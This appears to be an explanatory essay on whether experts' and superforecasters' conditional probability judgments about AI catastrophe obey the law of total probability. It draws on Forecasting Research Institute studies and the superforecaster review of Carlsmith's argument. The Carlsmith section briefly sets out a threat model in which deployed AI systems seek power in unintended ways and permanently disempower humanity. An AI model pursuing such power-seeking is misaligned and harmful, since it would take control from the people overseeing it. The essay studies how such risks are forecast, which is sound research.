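# Incoherence and bias in expert conditional probability judgments about AI risk

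## What conditional questions ask and what the probability rules require

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some very large harm, usually by a stated date. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI specialists and practised forecasters for the chance that the human population falls below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Nobody will learn the answer in time to do anything about it, but people can observe earlier and much less dramatic events.

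Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The developer has to decide whether to release the model, and a regulator has to decide whether to step in. Both need to know how much the finding raises the probability of a catastrophe, but the test report doesn't include that number, so someone has to estimate it by judgment. It is better to make the estimate before the test result comes in, because the developer can then decide in advance which results would stop a release. Forecasters therefore have to answer a conditional question: if the test gives this result, how likely is a catastrophe?

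The catastrophe is the *ultimate question*, U. The test result is a *crux*, c, a nearer event whose occurrence would change a person's estimate for U. The *unconditional probability* P(U) is what the person gives to U with nothing else assumed, and the *conditional probability* P(U|c) is what the same person gives to U on the assumption that c happens. The standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the ratio formula, is

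P(U|c) = P(U and c) / P(c), provided P(c) is not zero.

The conditional probability is the share of futures in which the test goes badly that also contain the catastrophe, with each future weighted by how likely it is.

Two misreadings are common enough to head off here. P(U|c) is not a claim that c causes U. A bad test result kills nobody; it is evidence about what the model can do, and McCaslin and colleagues deliberately let their interviewees name cruxes with no causal link to extinction. Nor is P(U|c) a prediction of what the person will say once c has happened. Bayesian theory does tell someone who learns c, and nothing more than c, to move to P(U|c). But real test results arrive with details and reactions attached, and those can move the estimate too. (Whether forecasters in fact move as they said they would is an open question, which McCaslin and colleagues propose to check as their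 first cruxes resolve in 2030.)

The people who answer such questions mostly come from two groups. An *expert* here is someone with professional or academic knowledge of AI or its risks, but not necessarily a record of good forecasts. Of the 21 experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed, 13 had worked directly on AI risk, for example in technical safety or governance, and most of the others came from neighbouring fields such as machine learning. The researchers found them through their own funders and networks and did not consider them representative. These experts were indeed more pessimistic than those in an earlier, larger tournament. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, while the median expert in the tournament put it at 3%.

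A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts. Seven of the eight in the same study received that title from the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc., and the eighth had a comparable record. They demonstrated their skill on questions that resolve soon, and no one knows how well it carries over to questions about the year 2100.

### The law of total probability and its bounds

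Either c happens or it does not. Every future that contains U therefore falls into one of two piles, U with c and U without c, and since the piles do not overlap, their probabilities add up:

P(U) = P(U and c) + P(U and not c).

The ratio formula, multiplied out, turns each term on the right into a product. The result is the *law of total probability*:

P(U) = P(c)P(U|c) + P(not c)P(U|not c).

So P(U) is a weighted average of the two conditional answers and must lie between them. If a bad test result would raise a person's estimate, a clean result must lower it, at least slightly, unless they were already certain how the test would go.

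Surveys often leave out P(U|not c), as McCaslin and colleagues did, and then the law gives a range instead of a single value. The missing answer is a probability, so it cannot be below 0 or above 1. Putting in 0 gives the smallest possible P(U). Putting in 1 gives P(c)P(U|c) + 1 − P(c), which rearranges into the upper limit:

P(c)P(U|c) ≤ P(U) ≤ 1 − P(c)(1 − P(U|c)).

For rare catastrophes, the lower limit is almost always the one that constrains P(U). The survey software in *Conditional Trees* checked this limit and prompted people to revise when their P(U) did not exceed P(c)P(U|c). The probability rules also allow the two to be equal, which happens when the catastrophe cannot occur without the crux.

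Dividing the lower limit by P(c) gives P(U|c) ≤ P(U)/P(c), and dividing again by P(U) gives a cap on the *relative risk*, the factor by which the crux multiplies a person's estimate:

P(U|c) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(c).

If a person gives an event an even chance of happening, learning that it happened can at most double their estimate, because their present estimate is the average of what they would say if the event happened and what they would say if it didn't. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and the bad test result at 50% can coherently say at most 2% for extinction given that result, however frightening it would be. An estimate can rise many times over only if the person thought the event was unlikely.

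### A worked example

A person gives four answers: P(c) = 20%, P(U|c) = 30%, P(U|not c) = 5% and P(U) = 20%. No single one of them looks strange. The first three imply

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%,

and the person said 20%. The *coherence gap*, the stated P(U) minus the implied one, is 10 percentage points.

Without the third answer, this inconsistency would be undetectable, because P(c) and P(U|c) alone allow any P(U) from 6% to 86%, including the stated 20%. The gap between the stated 20% and the implied 10% also affects how informative the test looks. A bad result raises the risk to 1.5 times the stated figure but 3 times the implied one.

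The law cannot show which answer is faulty. The person could restore agreement by lowering P(U) to 10%, or by raising P(U|not c) to 17.5%, P(U|c) to 80%, or P(c) to 60%. These repairs describe very different views of the world. Choosing among them takes either more thought from the person or a rule from outside the probability calculus, such as least squares, which spreads the change over all the answers.

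### Why coherence is wanted

*Coherence* means that a person's probabilities agree with one another under these rules. The oldest argument for it is based on betting. It treats a probability of 75% as a fair price of $75, for buyer or seller, for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. In the simplest case, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial will pay $105 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, and so lose $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

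The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined conditional probabilities using conditional bets. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) sets out his definition, under which a bet on U given c counts only if c happens; otherwise no money changes hands. With tickets for such bets, a bookmaker can guarantee that the person in the worked example loses money, trading only at that person's own prices. The table shows the person's gain or loss in dollars on each ticket.

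| The person's trade | c and U | c, no U | U, no c | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $100 on U for $20 | +80 | −20 | +80 | −20 |
| Sells $100 on U given c for $30 | −70 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells $100 on U given not c for $5 | 0 | 0 | −95 | +5 |
| Sells $25 on c for $5 | −20 | −20 | +5 | +5 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The three tickets the person sells add up to a $100 ticket on U, for which they receive $10. They pay $20 for the same ticket, so they lose $10, which is the coherence gap times the $100 stake.

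Taken as a warning about money, the argument is weak. People can refuse to bet, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, a bookmaker who took the other side of every trade would hand the incoherent person a sure gain. The argument also assumes that bets which are fair one at a time are fair together, which fails for someone with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. And a bet on extinction is a peculiar object in any case. (During the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain did place a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.)

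The better reading goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. This is a practical problem for AI risk, because a regulator who asks the person in the example directly would get 20%, but would get 10% on the same day by asking about the test first and doing the arithmetic.

De Finetti's second argument needs no bookmaker, only a way of scoring forecasts. The *quadratic* or Brier score charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This score rewards honesty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through a person who believes 60%: announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and shading it to 65% raises that to 0.2425.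 (A penalty equal to the plain distance lacks this property. It would reward the shading, with an expected penalty of 0.47 instead of 0.48.)

De Finetti proved that an incoherent set of forecasts can always be beaten under the quadratic score, whatever happens, by some rival set, and that a coherent set never can. Predd and colleagues extended the result to every continuous scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way, though their theorem covers unconditional forecasts only. De Finetti's own version includes conditional ones, which incur a penalty only if their condition comes true. The worked example shows it in action. Let a rival forecaster say P(c) = 21.2%, P(U|c) = 35%, P(U|not c) = 10% and P(U) = 15.3%, which is coherent. The total penalties are then:

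| What happens | Original answers | Coherent rival |
|---|---|---|
| c and U | 1.7700 | 1.7609 |
| c, no U | 0.7700 | 0.7669 |
| U, no c | 1.5825 | 1.5724 |
| Neither | 0.0825 | 0.0784 |

The rival scores better in every row. The person could have done better without knowing anything more about AI, just by being consistent. The margins are at most about a hundredth of a point, though, while either forecaster's score differs by well over a full point between a good outcome and a bad one. Other rivals also beat the person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) records a related objection, that different rivals may win under a different scoring rule. The theorem shows that a better set of probabilities exists, but not what the person ought to believe.

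### Coherence, accuracy, disagreement and shared bias

A coherent set of answers can be badly wrong. Someone who gives catastrophe a 99% probability, both overall and conditional on either test result, satisfies every rule above. So does someone who answers one in a million in all three cases, yet at least one of these people is far off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that coherence alone permits states of mind "we would normally call crazy". Coherence doesn't even guarantee that people will respond to evidence in the sensible direction. A person can coherently become less confident that the next raven is black after seeing a hundred black ones, and can likewise lower their probability of catastrophe after a failed safety test.

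Incoherence between a direct answer and an implied one sets a minimum on how inaccurate at least one of them must be. If the direct answer is 20% and the implied one is 10%, at least one is 5 points or more from the best-supported figure, whatever that figure is. Potash (2026) uses this minimum in *Latent Coherence*, which tested language models against the law of total probability and scored their accuracy separately. A small gap does not guarantee that either answer is accurate, and a person can close a gap by changing the one answer that was sound.

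Incoherence is a conflict among one person's own answers, and it is easily confused with disagreement between people. In *Conditional Trees*, the superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts who took the survey put it at 16.8%, but this difference is not evidence that anyone in either group is incoherent. Averaging can also make a group of coherent people look incoherent. Suppose one person gives 10% to the crux and 10% to catastrophe given the crux, a second gives 90% to each, and both think catastrophe is impossible without the crux. If both are coherent, their unconditional probabilities of catastrophe are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. But the crux and the conditional probability each average 50%, which implies a 25% probability of catastrophe. A report that gave only the averages would show a 16-point gap even though both people are coherent.

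Bias shared by many people is harder to detect than incoherence or disagreement, because it can leave the answers both coherent and in agreement. Suppose everyone on a panel says that P(U) = 10% and P(c) = 20%. When asked next for P(U|c), they all stay close to the number they just gave and say 11%, with 9.75% for P(U|not c). These answers satisfy the law of total probability exactly. So would 30% and 5%, but then the same test result would triple their estimate of the risk instead of barely changing it. Neither checking each person's arithmetic nor measuring the spread of opinion within each panel would show which panel was biased. Detecting the bias requires comparing the answers with either the outcome, which for extinction comes too late to be useful, or the answers of a similar group asked the same question in a different order or in different words.

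## Answers that break the law of total probability

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed enormously about AI risk and spent eight weeks asking them for probabilities, many of them conditional. In an appendix to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which describes the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report very few logically impossible answers. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, partly because of when the researchers counted those answers and partly because of a question they left out.

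### The adversarial collaboration

An *adversarial collaboration* brings together people on opposite sides of a dispute to work out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were "skeptics", who had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven participants were "concerned", and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. They were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

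The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31 hours reading, arguing on a forum and meeting an opponent by video call every two weeks. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

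Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidate cruxes, most of them events that would either happen or not by 2030. The staff turned 33 of these into questions meant to take about ten minutes each, and developed four of the most promising into questions meant to take an hour. If all 22 people had answered all 37 questions, there would have been 814 sets of answers. The researchers counted 647.

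Each set had three numbers: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). Nobody had to say how likely a catastrophe was if the crux did *not* happen. The researchers filled in that figure themselves, by rearranging the law of total probability:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c)P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c)).

One concerned participant, for example, gave a probability of 52% to a crux about explosive economic growth and only 1% to catastrophe if that growth occurred. The researchers imputed 19.8% for catastrophe without that growth, which fits an overall estimate of about 10%. The participant may well have agreed with 19.8% but did not give that figure themselves.

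### Thirteen sets out of 647

The researchers checked the forecasts for coherence after collecting them, whereas McCaslin and colleagues built their check into the survey. A set of forecasts failed if the formula above gave a negative number, which means that P(U) was below its lower limit, P(c)P(U|c).

When a set failed, the researchers asked the participant to revise it. They dropped six sets because the participant declined or the revised set still failed. They dropped another seven because the imputed P(U|not c) was exactly 0% or 100%. The rules of probability allow those values, but the researchers thought them highly implausible for these questions and treated them as mistakes. In total, they dropped 13 sets, or 2%, which Rosenberg and colleagues interpreted as evidence that the participants were competent and had made a few honest errors.

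Only six of the 13 sets broke a rule. That is 0.9% of all sets, but it counts only the failures that remained after participants were asked to fix them. The appendix does not report how many sets failed at first. If participants repaired half of their failures when asked, about 12 sets failed at first, or just under 2%. If they repaired nine in ten, about 60 did, or over 9%. The original rate is the relevant one for an ordinary survey, where nobody asks experts to correct their answers, and it can't be calculated from the final rate alone.

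The 647 sets also came from only 22 people. The appendix does not show how the six failures were distributed among them, so they could be single slips by six people or repeated errors by one person who never understood the task. The participants were not typical respondents either. The organisers had given them material explaining how the project would score cruxes, and one skeptic lowered an overall forecast from 1.5% to 1% to match a calculation on another question.

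Four of the 13 dropped sets belonged to a single crux, about whether superforecasters would change their minds on AI risk. At most 22 people answered it, so the researchers lost at least 18% of its answers. Skeptics also expected to learn the most from this crux. On the project's measure of informativeness, the median skeptic's value for it was more than twenty times that for the next crux. The failures and the high value are probably related, because a set fails the check when P(U|c) is far above P(U) and P(c) is not tiny, and people should expect a question with both features to change their forecasts.

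Most of the other questions were hard to fail. On 17 of the 37, the median skeptic's value on that measure was zero to the precision reported, meaning they expected the answer not to change their estimate. A person who gives the same number for P(U|c) as for P(U) passes the check whatever they say about the crux. The 2% is therefore an average over a few demanding questions and many that were easy to pass.

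### What three numbers can reveal

Rosenberg and colleagues concede that some sets may have been coherent by accident, as even a chimpanzee throwing darts would manage sometimes. It is possible to work out how often. Write p for P(c) and q for P(U|c). The probability rules allow P(U) to be anywhere from pq to 1 − p(1 − q), and the width of that range is

1 − p(1 − q) − pq = 1 − p.

The q cancels, so the permitted range is 1 − p wide. If a person answers all three questions with independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, P(U) falls in that range with probability 1 − p. The average of 1 − p is one half, so the person passes 50% of the time. A quarter of such sets of answers fall below the lower limit and a quarter above the upper one, so a researcher who checked only for answers below the lower limit, the failure the appendix describes, would pass 75% of them.

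The participants were not choosing numbers uniformly, and for the skeptics this comparison understates how informative the check is. Suppose P(U) stays fixed at some value u and only the other two answers are random. The chance of passing both limits is then −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u). At u = 20%, the concerned group's final median, this is again about 50%. At u = 0.1%, the median skeptic's initial answer, it is only 0.8%. Skeptics who chose the other two answers at random would have failed almost every time, so their success shows that they weren't answering at random.

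A more realistic worry is that people stay too close to the number they have already given, which the check cannot detect. Someone who gave the skeptics' median answers on a leading crux about dangerous-capability tests would put catastrophe at 0.1% overall, the crux at 1%, and catastrophe if the crux happens at 0.25%. The law of total probability allows that last answer to be as high as 10%, so it could be forty times too low and still pass. A low failure rate would therefore be expected whether people had thought carefully about the crux or barely at all.

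Inconsistencies in the other direction also go undetected. The person in the earlier worked example gave a 5% probability to catastrophe without the crux, and had a coherence gap of 10 points. If nobody asks for that 5%, the formula supplies 17.5% instead and the gap disappears. In general, a coherence gap of g becomes an error of g/(1 − P(c)) in the imputed answer. The error is 12.5 points here, and would be ten times the gap for a crux with a 90% probability.

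This matters for more than counting errors, because the imputed figure goes into the calculation of how informative a crux is. In the example, the person would be at 30% after a bad test result and 5% after a clean one, a difference of 25 points. After imputation the difference is 12.5 points, and the test looks half as useful as the person thinks it is. (The institute's GitHub account, forecastingresearch, hosts the project's anonymised data and code, so an outsider could measure how close the surviving sets came to the limits. The missing answers would still be missing.)

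### Coherence checks in economic forecasts

A later survey asked for the answers that the adversarial collaboration had to impute, but its questions were about quantities such as economic growth, employment and wealth inequality in 2030 and 2050, not catastrophe. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026.

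The survey described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked respondents for the probability of each. Respondents then forecast each economic quantity four times, once with no scenario assumed and once under each scenario. Because the scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, the four forecasts should be consistent with the three probabilities, and the researchers could test whether they were.

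They used seven rules, which test rather different things:

| What the rule flagged | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
| An unconditional forecast very far from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by the person's own probabilities | Incoherence, within a wide tolerance |
| An unconditional forecast outside the range of the three scenario forecasts | Incoherence |
| Scenario forecasts that did not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid | Unusual, but allowed |
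| An effect of AI progress in the opposite direction to that of more than 85% of respondents | Disagreement with other people |
| Opposite effects of AI progress in 2030 and 2050 | Unusual, but allowed |
| A value outside broad limits, such as growth below −2% or above 30% a year | Probably a typing error |
| Unemployment and the shares of three job types adding up to more than 100% | Inconsistency between answers on different outcomes |

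The weighted-average rule is the closest relative of the law of total probability, but it hardly tests it. As printed, it flags a response only when the stated and implied forecasts differ by more than five times the stated one. A person who forecasts 2.5% growth would have to imply more than 15%, or less than −10%. For the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, the rule can never catch anybody with a normal forecast: someone who says 61% would have to imply a rate above 366%. (Some tolerance is reasonable. Respondents gave medians, and medians do not average exactly as probabilities do.)

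The range rule excludes more answers. If someone's median growth forecast is 2% under slow progress, 3% under moderate and 8% under rapid, their overall median can't be 1% or 9%, however likely the scenarios are. But the rule ignores the scenario probabilities. If the person gives them 40%, 50% and 10%, the weighted average is 3.1%, yet an overall forecast of 7.5% would still pass both this rule and the weighted-average rule.

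The researchers emailed every expert and superforecaster whose answers had triggered a flag, explained the rule and showed them the flagged answers. They told them they did not have to change answers that reflected their beliefs, and offered $50 to those who reported spending substantial time on the review. They did not contact the general public. Afterwards they removed only the forecasts that still broke the range rule.

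Karger and colleagues do not report what share of respondents initially triggered a flag, but their charts show how many people remained after the process. The charts include only people whose forecasts for both 2030 and 2050 were kept.

| Group | Respondents before | Left for economic growth | Left for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 (7% removed) | 60 (13% removed) |
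| AI experts | 52 | 47 (10% removed) | 47 (10% removed) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 (8% removed) | 34 (11% removed) |
| General public | 401 | 261 (35% removed) | 226 (44% removed) |

The public's failure rates are more interesting here because they are for first answers, which nobody had invited people to correct. For growth in 2030 alone, 26% of the public failed. Four numbers drawn at random from the same range would fail half the time, because the unconditional forecast would be the highest or lowest of the four half the time. The public therefore did about halfway between perfectly and randomly on a rule that is quite easy to satisfy.

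The 26% figure is not a good estimate of the experts' unobserved first-answer rate, because economists presumably find questions about economic growth easier than the public does. Still, the experts' rate was 7% to 13% even after a personal email, a description of the error and the prospect of $50, well above the 2% in the adversarial collaboration. I would not make much of that comparison either, because the range rule was applied to more answers and each person had two chances to fail it.

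More people failed a stricter test in the same paper. For some questions, respondents also gave a low and a high forecast, both overall and for rapid progress. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and is nearly sure that growth would then exceed 3.1%. The overall probability of growth above 3.1% must then be nearly 20% or more. If the economist's overall forecast gives it only a 10% chance, the forecasts are inconsistent, whatever the economist believes about the other scenarios. They violate the same lower limit, P(c)P(U|c) ≤ P(U), with U now standing for high growth instead of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues found that between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and date, were incoherent in roughly this way. Some of these failures may be artefacts, because the researchers had to fit a smooth curve to three numbers per forecast, and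 a symmetrical curve fits a lopsided belief badly.

The group results barely changed. The economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their unconditional median stayed at 2.5%. For experts, this comparison mixes the effect of revising answers with the effect of removing them. The public's figures show the effect of removal alone. Their median for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 5% to 4.5% when about a third of the respondents were removed. The median can stay stable even if many individual answers are incoherent, as long as the errors fall on both sides of it. It is unclear how far these results apply to forecasts of catastrophe, where respondents have no historical chart to look at and many of the probabilities are well below 1%.

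### Expected changes of mind

The law of total probability also constrains what people can expect to believe later. Suppose that by 2030 a forecaster will have learned exactly one of several things, e₁ to eₙ. Then

P(U) = P(e₁)P(U|e₁) + … + P(eₙ)P(U|eₙ).

If the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule, each P(U|e) on the right is the forecast they will give in 2030 after learning e. The right-hand side is therefore the average of their possible 2030 forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each one is, and it must equal today's forecast. Someone who expects their estimate to be higher on average in 2030 should raise it now.

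Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*, and *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses it as the standard for judging how forecasts of a single event change over time. Rises and falls need not be equally likely. A person whose forecast is 1% can coherently expect a 5% chance of rising to 10.5% and a 95% chance of falling to 0.5%, because the weighted average is 1%. They can't coherently expect a large rise in some futures with no fall in the others.

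They also cannot consider a large rise very likely. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because those futures alone would bring the average above 0.1%.

One skeptic, listed as Participant 21, applied this rule without anyone pointing it out. They had started at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, they asked how likely the events of the next seven years were to change that forecast, and suggested maybe 50%, with any change almost certainly upward. Then they realized the forecast might already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

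The direction of the correction was right, but its size depends on something Participant 21 did not state. Call the original forecast f, and suppose that a revision would multiply it by r. With a 50% chance of revising and a 50% chance of staying put, the expected future forecast is f(1 + r)/2. If the revision would be a doubling, today's forecast should rise by half. A tenfold increase today makes sense only if the revision would have been about nineteenfold, and even then seven uneventful years should bring the forecast back down to f. (The participant later moved up by another factor of ten, to 0.0001%, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The table of updates labels this second change as downward, but the figures go up.)

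This has little practical importance when the forecast is one in a million, but the same reasoning applies to a forecaster at 20%, where it would matter a lot. If they see an even chance of moving to 40% by 2030 and otherwise expect to stay at 20%, their forecast today should be 30%.

The rule does not cover changes of mind that aren't responses to evidence about the world. For example, one skeptic corrected a typing error, and another raised their forecast after realising that a collapse followed by extinction after 2100 would count. People can also coherently expect to be worn down by argument or to copy their colleagues, as long as they don't think the resulting forecast will be better informed than their present one.

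Actual revisions are harder to interpret than expected ones. A person's revisions should average zero across all the futures they thought possible, but the participants experienced only one of those futures. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project and none raised them. This could reflect a trend that they should have anticipated, but three of the six cited the same development, an unexpectedly serious policy response to AI that spring. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to test a series of forecasts using only the revisions, without knowing whether extinction occurs. Such a test would still need many forecasts exposed to different news, which two months of one project do not provide.

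### Measuring the true rate

To measure how often experts break the law of total probability, a researcher has to ask for all four probabilities, P(U), P(c), P(U|c) and P(U|not c), and record the first answers before anyone sees a warning. Potash made the equivalent comparison for language models. The adversarial collaboration would have needed one more question per crux. Checking all four numbers is much more sensitive than checking three. Random answers pass the three-number check half the time, but four random answers satisfy the law to within 5 percentage points only about one time in ten.

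With four answers, a simple pass rate is no longer useful because hardly anyone will match the law exactly. Hess and Levine (2024) treat incoherence as a matter of degree in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* and look for the coherent set of probabilities closest to the stated ones. For AI risk, the gap should probably be reported both in percentage points and as a ratio, because a half-point gap that is trivial for someone at 25% is five times the estimate of someone at 0.1%.

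Part of any gap will be noise, because people round their answers and may not give the same number twice even when nothing has happened in between. Asking for P(U) a second time would show how much of the gap is noise. If a person's two direct answers differ as much as the direct and implied ones do, the gap is no evidence that conditional questions are especially difficult for them.

If the four questions appear together on one page, a numerate respondent can calculate the last answer from the other three, and the researcher ends up testing arithmetic. Asking them weeks apart leaves time for the respondent to learn something, so an inconsistency could be an honest change of mind. A reasonable compromise is to ask all four in one sitting, scattered among questions about other cruxes, with earlier answers hidden and the order varied between respondents.

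## Chains of conditional steps against a direct overall estimate

Instead of asking how one crux changes the risk, a forecaster can break a catastrophe into several steps, give each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B),

which follows from the ratio formula and holds for any events whatever. Coherent people would therefore get the same total for A, B and C together whether they multiplied or answered directly. Real people's totals sometimes differ by a factor of several hundred, and forecasters disagree about which number to trust when that happens.

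### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity can realistically reach, so it need not involve extinction.

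All six premises concern the period up to 2070. The last column shows the final median answers of superforecasters who later reviewed the argument.

| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | His running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
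| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

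The third and fifth premises lower Carlsmith's total the most. He gave the third only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before anyone deployed the systems. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Adding only ten percentage points to each of the first five premises brings the product to 12%. In his original sensitivity tests, low and high values for the premises produced totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind, so the later doubling was no larger than the variation he had already noticed.

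Carlsmith acknowledged several weaknesses in the method. People may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The final probability may also depend on how many premises the author uses, since people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for example if someone deploys a dangerous system by accident, or builds one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. But he did not think a direct forecast was obviously better, because it can obscure how many separate things have to happen.

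As a partial check he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is weak confirmation of the original 5%, because he had tried to make the two versions agree and was by then used to thinking in six steps. They don't quite agree, either. The short version drops the requirement of strong incentives and the trillion-dollar threshold, so it covers every scenario in the long version and some others, and it can't be less probable than 5.1%. (The discrepancy is about what one would expect from rounding every premise to the nearest 5%.)

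### What Good Judgment's superforecasters did

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc. for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first answered alone in September 2022. They then debated on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023. The final median probability for Carlsmith's whole argument was 1%.

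Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters judged the first three premises more likely and the last three much less likely. The sixth premise is partly an ethical judgment about how bad a future under AI control would be, so disagreement about it is only partly about what will happen.

Multiplying the group's final medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% it estimated directly. But multiplying the medians from the first, isolated round gives 0.9%, three times the direct estimate of 0.3% in that round. The product of a group's medians or averages can differ from its direct estimate even when every individual is coherent, so the first-round answers of individual superforecasters are more useful.

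Seventeen of the 21 gave a single usable number for every premise and for the overall risk. (One of the others answered twice, under two definitions of strategic awareness, and another put the overall risk at "20% or around 0%".) For 13 of those 17, the overall figure is the product of the six premises, give or take rounding. The other four are these:

| Superforecaster | Product of the six premises | Stated overall risk |
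|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The 13 matches between the overall estimate and the product of the steps are weak evidence of coherence. These people almost certainly multiplied and wrote down the answer, because it is very unlikely that so many would each get the same number by two independent routes. Near the end of its survey, Good Judgment asked whether the product differed much from what the person would have said directly, but anyone who had done the multiplication had already seen the result by then.

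Four respondents gave overall estimates that differed from the product of their conditional steps. Non-expert 6's estimates were incoherent on any reading, because the total risk cannot be smaller than one part of it. The other three gave overall estimates higher than their products, which they could in principle defend by saying that catastrophe might happen without all six premises being true. For AI expert 4, this would mean that more than 99% of the risk lay outside the argument, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that this person had a general sense that the risk was around 5% and never reconciled it with the steps.

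Earlier reviewers of the report, mostly philosophers and people working on AI risk, show the same pattern. Nine of them gave probabilities for all six premises, and for eight of the nine, the overall estimate was close to the product of those probabilities. The exception was the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44% but who put the overall risk at 65%. He had also objected that multi-stage estimates tend to come out too low.

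Good Judgment's group also gave a more direct estimate of the probability that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. The median was 6%. The group's median probability of AGI by 2070 was 40%, so a person who held both median views would see a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and such a catastrophe follows by 2200.

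This is more than twice the 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but the two figures don't conflict. The direct question covers another 130 years and includes any loss of control, whether or not the system deliberately seeks power. It also conditions on more capable machines, since the group must have regarded AGI as a harder milestone than APS systems, to which they gave 80% by 2070. Good Judgment's table of individual forecasts has no entries for this question, so the answers can't be compared person by person.

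Rosenberg and colleagues report that two participants in the adversarial collaboration compared a chain of conditional steps with their direct overall estimate. One found that the product of the steps was about a hundredth of their stated forecast. The other, a skeptic, lowered their forecast from 1.5% to 1% to match a calculation.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people should not forecast this way at all. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a probability of at most 50%. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%.

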